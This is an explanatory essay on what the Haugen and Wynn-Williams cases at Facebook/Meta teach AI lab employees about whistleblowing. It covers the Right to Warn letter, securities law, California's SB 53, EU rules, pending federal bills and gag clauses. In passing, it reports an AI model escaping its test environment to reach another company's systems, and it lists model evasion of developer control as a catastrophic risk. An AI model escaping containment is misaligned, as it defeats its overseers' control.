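# Lessons from Facebook and Meta whistleblowers for AI lab employees

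## What Haugen and Wynn-Williams did, and what the Right to Warn letter asked

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, or to the public. Two of the best known in the technology industry worked at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied a large amount of internal research and in 2021 gave it to US regulators, Congress and the press. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a policy executive, published a memoir in 2025 about her years at the company, and a day later an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it.

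Between those two events, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The letter asked the companies to promise not to retaliate. Retaliation is any harm that an employer inflicts on someone for making a report, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit. The Meta cases matter to AI employees because they show what happened to two people who did roughly what the signatories wanted to be free to do.

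### Frances Haugen, 2021

Haugen had worked at Google, Pinterest and Yelp before she joined Facebook in 2019. She told the Senate that she took the job because someone close to her had turned to extremism online (*Statement of Frances Haugen*, 2021). She was lead product manager for Civic Misinformation and later moved to counter-espionage. The civic work was part of Civic Integrity, a unit that dealt with risks to elections. Facebook dissolved the unit soon after the 2020 presidential election and says it spread the work among other units. Haugen told *60 Minutes* that this was when she stopped trusting Facebook's leaders to invest what safety required (CBS News, *Whistleblower*, 2021).

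Much of what Haugen copied was other people's work: research reports, slides and threads from an employee message board. In a 2021 study, Facebook staff estimated that the company might be acting on as little as 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech. In a separate study, 13.5 per cent of teenage girls said that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made thoughts of suicide worse. A 2019 report recorded complaints from European political parties that a change to the news feed's algorithm had pushed them towards more negative messages and more extreme positions.

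Accounts differ on how much material Haugen took. CBS News reported tens of thousands of pages, and WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer* (2023), a radio interview with Haugen, gives a figure of 22,000 pages. Quartz's *Frances Haugen knew it was time to blow the whistle at Facebook* instead reports some 22,000 documents. Pages are probably the right unit, since CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*, which draws on redacted copies, also counts in pages.

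Haugen's disclosures went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices what companies tell investors, and to the *Wall Street Journal*, television and the Senate. She was talking to a reporter months before her lawyers filed anything. *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022) transcribes a public conversation in which she says she approached Horwitz, of the *Journal*, on the day Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity. She kept working at the company, with long silences between messages. Then she discovered that Facebook did not let its staff live in Puerto Rico, where she had just moved, and that she would have to go back or resign. Horwitz flew out, and for about three weeks she searched the company's systems well outside her own job, while she learned from his questions what the public would want to know. He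 says he did not request particular files, but also that he was pushing her. Almost every morning she expected Facebook to catch her, but it never did. She left in May 2021.

Haugen's lawyer, John Tye, founded the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid. He first advised her to file with the SEC, he recalled in The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021). Haugen hesitated because she did not want to be adversarial toward the company. Tye persuaded her that filing on the theory that Facebook had misled its investors would give her legal protection against retaliation, and that the SEC was among the agencies most likely to act. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints in September 2021. Cullen's *Like. Share. Repost. Harm?* lists their subjects, which include the 2020 election, the attack on the Capitol, human trafficking, teenagers' health, special treatment for VIP accounts and the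 audience figures that Facebook gave advertisers.

The *Journal* began its series that same month without naming its source. Haugen had first wanted to stay anonymous, but her lawyers told her that Facebook would identify her and expose her on its own terms, and in August she decided to go public. She appeared on *60 Minutes* on 3 October and before a Senate subcommittee two days later, at the hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2021). Seventeen US news organisations then reviewed the redacted copies that Congress had received.

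Facebook mainly disputed how the documents had been selected and interpreted. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in a statement that they were cherry-picked, and the company told CBS News it was "just not true" that it encouraged bad content and did nothing. Outsiders could at least look into that dispute by reading the documents.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams, 2025

Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat and international lawyer, joined Facebook in 2011 after pitching her own job to the company. She rose to director of global public policy and worked closely with Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg. Facebook fired her in 2017. She believes it did so because she had accused her boss, Joel Kaplan, of sexual harassment. Meta told The Independent that it fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior", and that an investigation at the time had found her allegations misleading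 and unfounded. Kaplan has since become Meta's chief global affairs officer.

When Wynn-Williams left the company, she signed a severance agreement, a contract that usually gives a departing employee money in return for promises and a release of claims. Hers contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbids critical statements even if they are true and reveal nothing confidential. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) instead forbids sharing confidential information, so someone who has signed only an NDA may still criticise the company using public information.

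Wynn-Williams's memoir, *Careless People*, came out on 11 March 2025. Besides harassment, its main allegations concern China, Myanmar and advertising to teenagers, and the kind of evidence for them varies.

According to MacLellan's *Book fight* (2025), Wynn-Williams alleges that Zuckerberg sought a way into the Chinese market even if it meant letting Beijing censor what users saw. A letter to Zuckerberg from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) cites a three-year plan from 2014, code-named Project Aldrin. In Senate testimony on 9 April 2025, published in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), Wynn-Williams went further, saying that Meta had worked with the Chinese Communist Party to build and test censorship tools and that its executives had decided to give the party access to user data, including Americans' data. Senator Josh Hawley read out an internal document in which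 Facebook staff wrote that the company would agree to give the Chinese government access to *Chinese* users' data. The claim about Americans' data is weaker. Under questioning, she said that servers in China would have held both kinds of data, so the government could "potentially" have reached Americans' data. Meta called her claims false, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025), and maintains that it does not operate its services in China.

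Wynn-Williams's allegation about Myanmar concerns managers' attitudes more than the facts of what happened. Facebook had already acknowledged that it mishandled its role there, where posts on the platform fed violence against the Rohingya minority. Human Rights Myanmar's *Facebook whistleblower alleges “careless” management failed Myanmar* points out that she adds an inside view of managers who were "deeply unconcerned".

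Wynn-Williams bases her advertising claim partly on a confidential document that leaked in April 2017, while she still worked at Facebook. By her account, the company was offering advertisers the chance to reach thirteen-to-seventeen-year-olds when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". In her written answers to the Senate, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she said that such targeting was widespread throughout her years at the company. She could not recall an executive showing concern for the teenagers, but did recall worry that the public might find out.

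Meta dismissed the book as a mixture of "out-of-date and previously reported claims" and "false accusations about our executives". Calling a claim old doesn't deny it, and the complaint is partly fair for Myanmar and the 2017 document, which were publicly known in outline long before the book. Meta denies the harassment claim outright, and the public has to weigh her account against an investigation that Meta cites. A spokesman also accused her of avoiding the industry's usual fact-checking. Her publisher, Macmillan, answered that it had edited and vetted the book thoroughly.

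By then Meta had taken Wynn-Williams to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator settles a dispute instead of a court, as the parties' contract provides. On 12 March an emergency arbitrator temporarily barred her from promoting the book. She still testified to the Senate four weeks later.

Haugen spoke under her own name within five months of leaving, and anyone who doubted her could ask to see the documents. Wynn-Williams spoke nearly eight years after her dismissal, while bound by a contract not to disparage the company. She gave mainly testimony, though she also told the senators "I have the documents", offered several times to supply more, and said she had filed complaints with the SEC and the Justice Department. Still, most people first encountered her through her memoir. Readers of a memoir have to decide whether to trust the writer, which gives a company a strong reason to talk about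 the writer's performance at work.

### The Right to Warn letter, 2024

Haugen told the Senate that "almost no one outside of Facebook knows what happens inside Facebook". The AI employees' letter of 4 June 2024 starts from the same complaint. AI companies know much that outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and the signatories thought the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society.

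Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. He said that he had nothing to warn about at his own company and that he signed partly to show that the demand was not aimed only at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the most prominent AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

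The Right to Warn letter says that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". Many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated, so an employee who saw one might have no broken law to report. Jacob Hilton, who had left OpenAI, gave the example of its Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities. If the team responsible does not get enough time to do the tests properly, the company has broken a voluntary promise but probably no statute, and the employee can complain only to the company. The letter's premise is now somewhat out of date, because California has begun to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. According to AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, the governor signed the state's Transparency in Frontier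 Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025.

The signatories of the Right to Warn letter asked companies to commit to four principles. William Saunders, one of the signatories, sorted the principles by the kind of information each would allow people to share in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*.

1. *No gag on criticism.* A company would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and would not punish such criticism by touching "any vested economic benefit", chiefly shares that the employee has already earned. Saunders confines this to opinions and public facts, so no secret is in play. OpenAI had been asking leavers to sign non-disparagement terms or lose their equity.

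2. *An anonymous channel.* Current and former staff could take risk-related concerns, confidential details included, to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and could verify that the process hid their identity. Saunders wants all the recipients to get the report at once. His example of a bad channel is a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and would rather keep the matter quiet.

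3. *Open criticism.* Employees could also raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders draws that exception tightly. Trade secrets are details that would help a rival copy a system, whereas "confidential" can cover everything a company has not published. If colleagues openly admit among themselves that they do not care whether their system makes fair decisions, an employee could repeat it outside without giving away any technology.

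4. *Publication as a last resort.* A company would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk "after other processes have failed". Where an adequate anonymous channel exists, employees should try it first and never release more than they need to. Where none exists, they keep the freedom to go to the public. Saunders imagines a company that promises an answer within 30 days; an employee who hears nothing may then talk to a reporter.

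Haugen's case does not fit this last principle neatly. She was in touch with a reporter long before she filed with a regulator, and the principle would cover her only if Facebook had no adequate channel of its own for raising concerns.

### The quarrel over confidential information

In *The Open Letter*, published by CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, one early critic expected the Right to Warn letter to detail the dangers and was disappointed that it was about NDAs. That description is fair, but the signatories' point was that confidentiality agreements kept them from giving those details.

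Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made the more serious objection, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced at length in *OpenAI #8* (2024). Achiam accepted that whistleblower protections have to exist, and would have been content with a promise covering discussion of risk without confidential material. But he objected to giving safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will, based on their own judgement". He argued that disclosing a frontier lab's secrets can be dangerous, and that the policy would undermine an arrangement that had served safety well. Lab leaders had let employees talk in public about AI catastrophe as much as they liked, provided they did not leak. If employees broke that condition, product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to the meetings where decisions get made, and the researchers would know less about the risks they had gained the right to warn about.

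OpenAI's official answer was milder. According to Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024), the company agreed that debate was crucial, pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and said it had released all former employees from non-disparagement agreements. Like Achiam, it worried that disclosures might reach "bad actors". The hotline offered much less than the signatories had asked for, which included a route to regulators and to an independent body.

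Amanda Askell, of the rival lab Anthropic, doubted the prediction about meetings. Colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay or stop the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This is one person's experience, and it concerns objections raised during meetings, while Achiam was at least as worried about what people might say outside them afterwards.

The signatories answer that publication is meant to be a threat nobody has to carry out. Saunders writes that if the other processes are "fair and responsive, this option should never be used". A company has little reason to build such a process if it faces no consequences for failing to. Hilton, too, spoke only of people who disclose "responsibly". The letter's wording supports the signatories on carte blanche, because the principle comes with conditions that Achiam's phrase leaves out.

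His point about judgement is stronger. The letter doesn't say who decides that a channel is "adequate" or has "failed", so until someone else is given that job, the employee has to decide, alone and probably angry. Saunders's 30-day limit would settle only the easy case, in which the company never replies. Mowshowitz thought the other three principles ought to be uncontroversial, but concluded that this one still went too far. He proposed splitting it, so that a company might keep the power to dismiss someone who leaks but should not sue or blacklist a person for sounding the alarm. He thought a regulator able to receive the information in confidence would be better still.

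## Protected disclosure: which concerns and which recipients the law covers

The law bars employers from punishing a whistleblower for making a protected disclosure. Whether a report qualifies depends on what it concerns and who receives it, and even an accurate report of a grave danger can fail on either count. The United States has no single whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, and the statutes for private-sector workers generally protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Congress had not written any of them to protect a product manager who reported that a social network was hurting teenagers.

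### How harm to users became a matter for the SEC

Haugen's lawyers got round this by accusing Facebook of misleading investors about the harms. A listed company may not mislead people about things that matter to the value of its shares, and all eight complaints that Just Security summarises accuse Facebook of doing so. The five-page complaint about teenagers starts with Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that he did not believe the platform harmed children. It contrasts this with internal research in which 17 per cent of teenage girls on Instagram said the app made eating problems such as anorexia worse. To show that this would matter to investors, the complaint argues that Facebook might lose users and advertising revenue if parents understood the harm, that some people would refuse to hold the shares on ethical grounds, and that others would fear tighter regulation.

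The method suited some complaints better than others. One alleged that Facebook overcharged advertisers because it counted people with several accounts more than once, which is close to ordinary financial fraud. The hate-speech complaint was weaker. Facebook had claimed to proactively remove over 90 per cent of the hate speech it identified. Haugen cited the internal estimate of 3 to 5 per cent, but that is a share of all hate speech, including what Facebook never found, so both figures could be true. The SEC would have had to decide whether Facebook's claim was misleading, which is harder than showing that it was false.

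Two federal acts protect people who report this kind of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders, certain other frauds or a breach of SEC rules. Employees may report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor, and those who are punished for it can win reinstatement and back pay. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 doubles the back pay, lets employees go straight to court, and offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money the SEC recovers.

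Dodd-Frank is stricter about who must receive the report. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, reported suspected securities law violations to senior managers, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not sue for retaliation under Dodd-Frank, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC.

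Tye, Haugen's lawyer, told The Markup that filing with the SEC is what triggers the protections of both acts. That is right for Dodd-Frank, but Sarbanes-Oxley would also have covered a report of fraud to her supervisor. Haugen copied the documents in the spring of 2021, and her lawyers filed in September. Under the 2018 ruling, Dodd-Frank would have given her no remedy if Facebook had caught and dismissed her in between.

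By September she had left, and lawyers disagreed about whether the protections still applied. Tye expected courts to follow precedents under other statutes that forbid retaliation after a job ends. Other lawyers were less certain, according to press coverage reproduced by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

### The documents that went to the press

On 30 September 2021, Facebook's head of safety told the Senate that the company "would never retaliate against someone for speaking to Congress". Arbel (2021) noted in *Could Facebook sue whistleblower Frances Haugen?* that this statement left the company free to take action against Haugen for giving documents to the *Wall Street Journal*. Another executive, Monika Bickert, kept calling the documents "stolen" and would not say whether Facebook would sue.

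Lisa Banks, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers for decades, told Arbel that Facebook could accuse Haugen of breaking her non-disclosure agreement, leaking trade secrets or defaming the company. Tye's best answer was that the agreement exempted communications with the SEC and Congress, but that exemption doesn't cover disclosures to a reporter. David Colapinto, another whistleblower lawyer, thought Sarbanes-Oxley might protect those, because Congress had modelled its wording on older environmental and nuclear-safety laws, under which the Secretary of Labor had protected people who spoke to the media.

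Colapinto's argument faced a serious obstacle in California. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a newspaper. Sarbanes-Oxley protects disclosures only to the recipients it lists, and the press is not among them.

Facebook did not sue Haugen. In the week of her testimony, three lawyers who represent whistleblowers predicted that it wouldn't, more because of publicity than law. Banks said that going after her would be a "disaster" for the company, and Neil Getnick thought it would look like a giant bullying a brave individual. Colapinto added that the public interest in the disclosures could make the non-disclosure agreement hard to enforce. None of the three had inside knowledge of Facebook's reasons. No court ever had to decide whether Haugen could lawfully give the documents to a newspaper,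 so her case sets no precedent for anyone else. Whistleblower Aid had already spent well over a quarter of a million dollars on it.

### What an AI employee could take to the SEC

Suppose a safety tester at an AI lab was evaluating whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. She believes that managers cut the evaluation short to meet a release date, and no law required them to finish it.

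To use Haugen's method, the tester would need to show that the lab made a false statement to investors, such as telling them that it completes such tests before every release. If the lab made no such promise, the managers may have been reckless, but they did not defraud anybody. The lab doesn't have to be publicly traded, because the rules against securities fraud also apply when a private company sells shares, and Dodd-Frank protects a person who reports that fraud to the SEC. In practice, though, a tester may never see a private lab's pitch to investors, because it is usually confidential.

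The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies, which already include Meta and Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. The act's whistleblower section covers companies with registered securities or a duty to file regular reports with the SEC, and that duty begins when the registration takes effect, not when the company files. From then on, the act protects staff who report suspected fraud to a manager or a member of Congress, not only those who report it to a regulator. They can also compare what they know with a public prospectus.

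If a company made false safety claims to customers, the tester could report them to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban on deceptive business practices. But the FTC Act neither protects whistleblowers as Dodd-Frank does nor offers them a reward, so the tester would depend on state law. California's general rule, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who tell a government agency, or someone with authority over them, about what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Even under that rule, the tester would need to point to a deceptive claim.

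### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, protects some reports of danger even where nobody has broken a law. Under the text on FindLaw, a "covered employee" needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She may report the danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate.

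The definitions, which stand in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, narrow this a good deal. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of shares does not count as damage, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* (2026). The incident must also take one of these forms:

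- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The catastrophic-risk rule sets a high bar. It covers a warning only if the employee has reason to expect danger to more than 50 people or to a billion dollars' worth of property. Sayidali and colleagues describe how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The rule would not have covered an employee who foresaw this unless they also had reason to expect danger on that scale.

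The tester probably counts as a covered employee, since the term means someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks courts may have to decide how far it extends beyond safety teams. Her bigger problem is evidence, because an unfinished test shows that the lab does not know how dangerous its model is, not that the model is dangerous. She has a good case if early results showed the model giving expert advice on pathogens, but little more than a suspicion if managers stopped the test before it found anything.

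SB 53 may give her an easier route. Large frontier developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the framework promised the full evaluation, the managers broke California law by stopping it, and any employee, covered or not, may report that. In 2024, Hilton could describe almost the same case as a broken promise that no statute enforced. Today, the lab has broken no law only if its framework left it free to stop early. Since companies write their own frameworks, they have some reason to keep them vague.

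If the lab punishes the employee, she has to show that her report was a contributing factor. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case runs and award lawyers' fees. The state can fine the lab at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI calls "meagre".

That burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53's catastrophic-risk rule would help little in such a dispute, however strong the evidence, because its list of incidents does not include child safety as such.

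SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, although LawAI notes that labs often hire them to test models. Early drafts did cover them, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

### The European rules

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It applies to employees, contractors, former staff and people who work for subcontractors. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they may go to a public authority without telling the company first. If they then suffer harm at work, the employer has to prove it acted for other reasons.

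The obvious authority is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It opened a reporting channel in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe the channel as the world's first to specialise in AI.

Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so cutting a test short could be a breach. The EU Whistleblower Directive can protect a tester who reports this if she reasonably believes it is a breach, even if she turns out to be wrong. It does not protect her if she knows that the lab met its legal duties.

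The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. A person may go public if they have reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action, normally within three months, or immediately if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. This rule resembles the last principle of the Right to Warn letter, and its deadline partly settles who decides that a channel has failed. But national courts in Europe enforce the protection, so a tester in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels but would struggle to use European law against an American employer that fires her.

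### The bills in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would set a lower bar than SB 53. A person could report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, with no threshold of 50 people. Reports could go to a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a manager. Independent contractors would have the same rights as employees. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these remedies or force the dispute into arbitration first.

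The bill went to the Senate's committee on health, education, labor and pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote, and in August they were still urging Congress to improve and pass it.

Gitau and colleagues, writing for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and a partner think tank in July 2026, want the words "failure to appropriately respond" removed from the bill. Under that wording, the tester would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the lab handled it badly, and the lab could cite almost any response in its defence, such as having stopped the test but added a filter. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI law. As it stands, a report that the lab had broken its SB 53 framework would not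 qualify for protection on that ground alone.

The bill may also not cover the tester if she works for an independent organisation with access to the lab's model, because she is then neither the lab's employee nor its contractor. According to the same analysis, equity makes up 44 to 57 per cent of engineers' pay at Anthropic, but courts have not settled whether "back pay" includes shares that an employee has yet to earn.

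The bill does not protect disclosures to the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, and concede that protecting direct public disclosure is "unprecedented in the US". "Unprecedented" is too strong, because in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about security cuts on flights. But he was a government employee, and private-sector staff have no comparable federal right.

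Other federal proposals give whistleblowers less prominence. The June 2026 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists whistleblower protections in its table of contents. By December the main contenders were the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills' regulators, evaluations and powers to block models, and mentions no protection for employees. The press release for the SAFE AI outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't mention any either. A summary can leave out a clause that the bill contains, but the omission fits the priorities in a September coalition letter from ARI (2026) and other groups, which demanded binding safety standards and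 independent audits as a minimum and put whistleblower protections among the further measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

### The labs' own channels

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

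LawAI sees several weaknesses. Nothing expressly stops a company from trying to work out who sent a report, and the company's own lawyers may run the channel. The tester also needs only good faith to use the channel but reasonable cause to sue over retaliation. She could therefore make a legitimate, honest report of a weak suspicion and still be unable to sue if her name gets out and the company retaliates.

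Company promises beyond this vary. OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in 2024 that forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. This promise is more useful to the tester, because her complaint is about a safety commitment and perhaps not about a law. But neither document gives her the remedies a statute would, and outsiders cannot easily compare the rest of the industry. The AI Whistleblower Initiative campaigns for labs to publish their policies.

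### Where the tester could go

The table shows what the tester would have to believe, on reasonable grounds, and whom she could then tell.

| Rule | What she must believe | Manager | Regulator | Legislator | Journalist | Outside contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank | The lab broke securities law | No | SEC only | No | No | Unclear |
| Sarbanes-Oxley (listed labs) | The lab defrauded shareholders or broke an SEC rule | Yes | Yes, federal | Yes, in Congress | Not in California | Covers staff of contractors' firms |
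| SB 53 | There is a catastrophic danger, or the lab broke SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| EU rules | The lab broke the AI Act | Yes | Yes | Same terms as a journalist | If authorities fail to act, or in an emergency | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | The lab mishandled a substantial danger or broke federal law | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Congress | No | Yes, but staff of outside evaluators may fall through |

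If the lab broke no law and misled no investor, SB 53 is the only rule in the table that helps her now, and only if she is an employee who can point to a catastrophic danger. She can then safely report to her manager or the Attorney General. Telling a member of Congress is risky, because SB 53 does not define "federal authority" and LawAI doubts that the term includes legislators. If she goes to a journalist, she has to rely, as Haugen did, on the company's fear of bad publicity.

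She would be better protected in the lab's New York office, because New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that serious harm to a single person can qualify as such a danger.

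## Gag clauses and private arbitration

A departing employee can sign away legal freedoms she would otherwise keep. Wynn-Williams did so in September 2017, two weeks after Facebook fired her, and Meta used the contract against her book more than seven years later. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, wrongly reports that she signed it during onboarding. The timing matters because a recruit who dislikes a clause can take another job, while someone who has just lost her job may need the severance money and health insurance.

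### The 2017 agreement

The main clauses appear in Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026), which opened her federal lawsuit against Meta. In section 9 of the severance agreement, she promised not to make any "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company, its staff, its products, its management or her own departure. The section exempts good-faith opinions offered in the course of later work, but only if they are not disparaging and use no confidential information. In return, Facebook promised not to disparage her publicly.

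Section 16(d) sent disputes over the agreement to arbitration under the rules of the American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers such cases. Wynn-Williams also agreed in section 4 to give up any money from claims that a government agency might bring on her behalf.

Section 9 let Meta pursue Wynn-Williams even if what she wrote was true, whereas a defamation claim fails if the statement is proved true. By her account, Meta's lawyers warned Macmillan on 6 March 2025, a day after it announced her book, that it might be liable for defamation. They did not mention the severance agreement. The next day, Meta filed for arbitration. It had not brought a defamation claim by the time she sued in June 2026.

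### The emergency hearing

Meta asked for an emergency order against Wynn-Williams and Macmillan to stop the book's publication. The arbitrator held a hearing without Wynn-Williams on 11 March, the day the book came out in the United States. She alleges that Meta had sent notice only to a defunct email address from its old personnel records. Meta emailed the order to a working address of hers the day the arbitrator issued it, and a process server brought a copy to her London home the next day. If that is right, Meta could have reached her before the hearing. She also claims that Meta deliberately avoided doing so, which is harder to prove.

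An arbitrator has power only over people who have agreed to arbitrate. Macmillan had signed nothing with Facebook, so the arbitrator concluded that he could not stop publication, and shops went on selling a memoir that its author may not recommend. His interim award of 12 March, which Meta posted on its website, orders Wynn-Williams:

- to make no disparaging, critical or detrimental comments about Meta, whether or not she believes them to be true;
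- to stop promoting the book, on a tour or otherwise;
- to stop publishing or distributing it, as far as that is in her control;
- not to repeat her earlier disparaging comments, as far as that is in her control;
- to retract those comments wherever they appear, with the same limit.

The ban on comments exempts anything that sections 4 and 9 of the severance agreement permit. The award does not define "promoting", and most of the later dispute has been about that word.

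The arbitrator thought Meta likely to win on the contract, for which the truth of her book is irrelevant, and he had no power over the book's publication. He left a second arbitrator to decide, after a full hearing, whether she had actually broken the agreement and whether it was valid. The ruling therefore doesn't support the announcement by Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, that it "affirms" that her "false and defamatory book should never have been published".

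### From a book tour to a silent panel

Arbitration has no public court file, so this account of the proceedings comes only from Wynn-Williams's complaint. She asked the emergency arbitrator to lift the award, and on 31 March 2025 he refused. He suggested that she could not even hold "informal discussions" with American or European legislators, because they or their aides might promote the book by "parroting" it.

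She testified to the Senate nine days later. Testimony at a hearing is not an informal discussion, and federal law makes it a crime to obstruct a congressional inquiry by threats, so Meta would have taken a serious risk by trying to stop her. When a reporter asked whether it would seek sanctions over her testimony, Meta declined to comment. But the arbitrator's remark could still make hearings less likely, because witnesses usually talk to committee staff first, and legislators have little reason to call a hearing if they have heard nothing in private.

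In the arbitration, Meta mainly seeks $50,000 for each breach of section 9, along with other damages and her proceeds from book sales linked to the breaches. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* puts her payout from Facebook at $780,000, so sixteen breaches would cost her more than she received. How much she might owe depends partly on whether a whole book counts as one breach or each critical sentence counts separately.

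The two sides paused the case for mediation. In March 2026 Meta accused her of "flagrant violations" of the award at British events where she had spoken about digital warfare and artificial intelligence. She says she mentioned neither Meta nor the book at any of them. By her account, Meta's case rested on other people having referred to the book, held up a copy or used its image in publicity. Meta asked for $1,500 per violation, its legal fees and whatever she had earned from the events.

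One of Meta's lawyers attended an event and took photographs. Wynn-Williams calls this surveillance, a charge Ortutay (2026) reports in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*. The conduct described in the complaint, attending public events and keeping records of them, is less sinister than the word suggests, but Wynn-Williams says it has made her doubt whether she can appear in public at all.

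The second arbitrator had confirmed that Wynn-Williams could speak about her other subjects. But in April he said she would probably break the award if she appeared at an event where she knew, or should have known, that her book would be on sale or her presence would encourage sales. Her lawyers asked whether it mattered that the Hay Festival's website linked to a separate bookseller. He declined to say, and postponed deciding on sanctions until the full hearing. Maitlis (2026), in *Emily Maitlis’s diary*, writes that Wynn-Williams cannot "technically" be near a copy in an airport bookshop. The arbitrator was talking about events at which she chose to appear, though her lawyers warned that his reasoning might also cover the airport bookshop.

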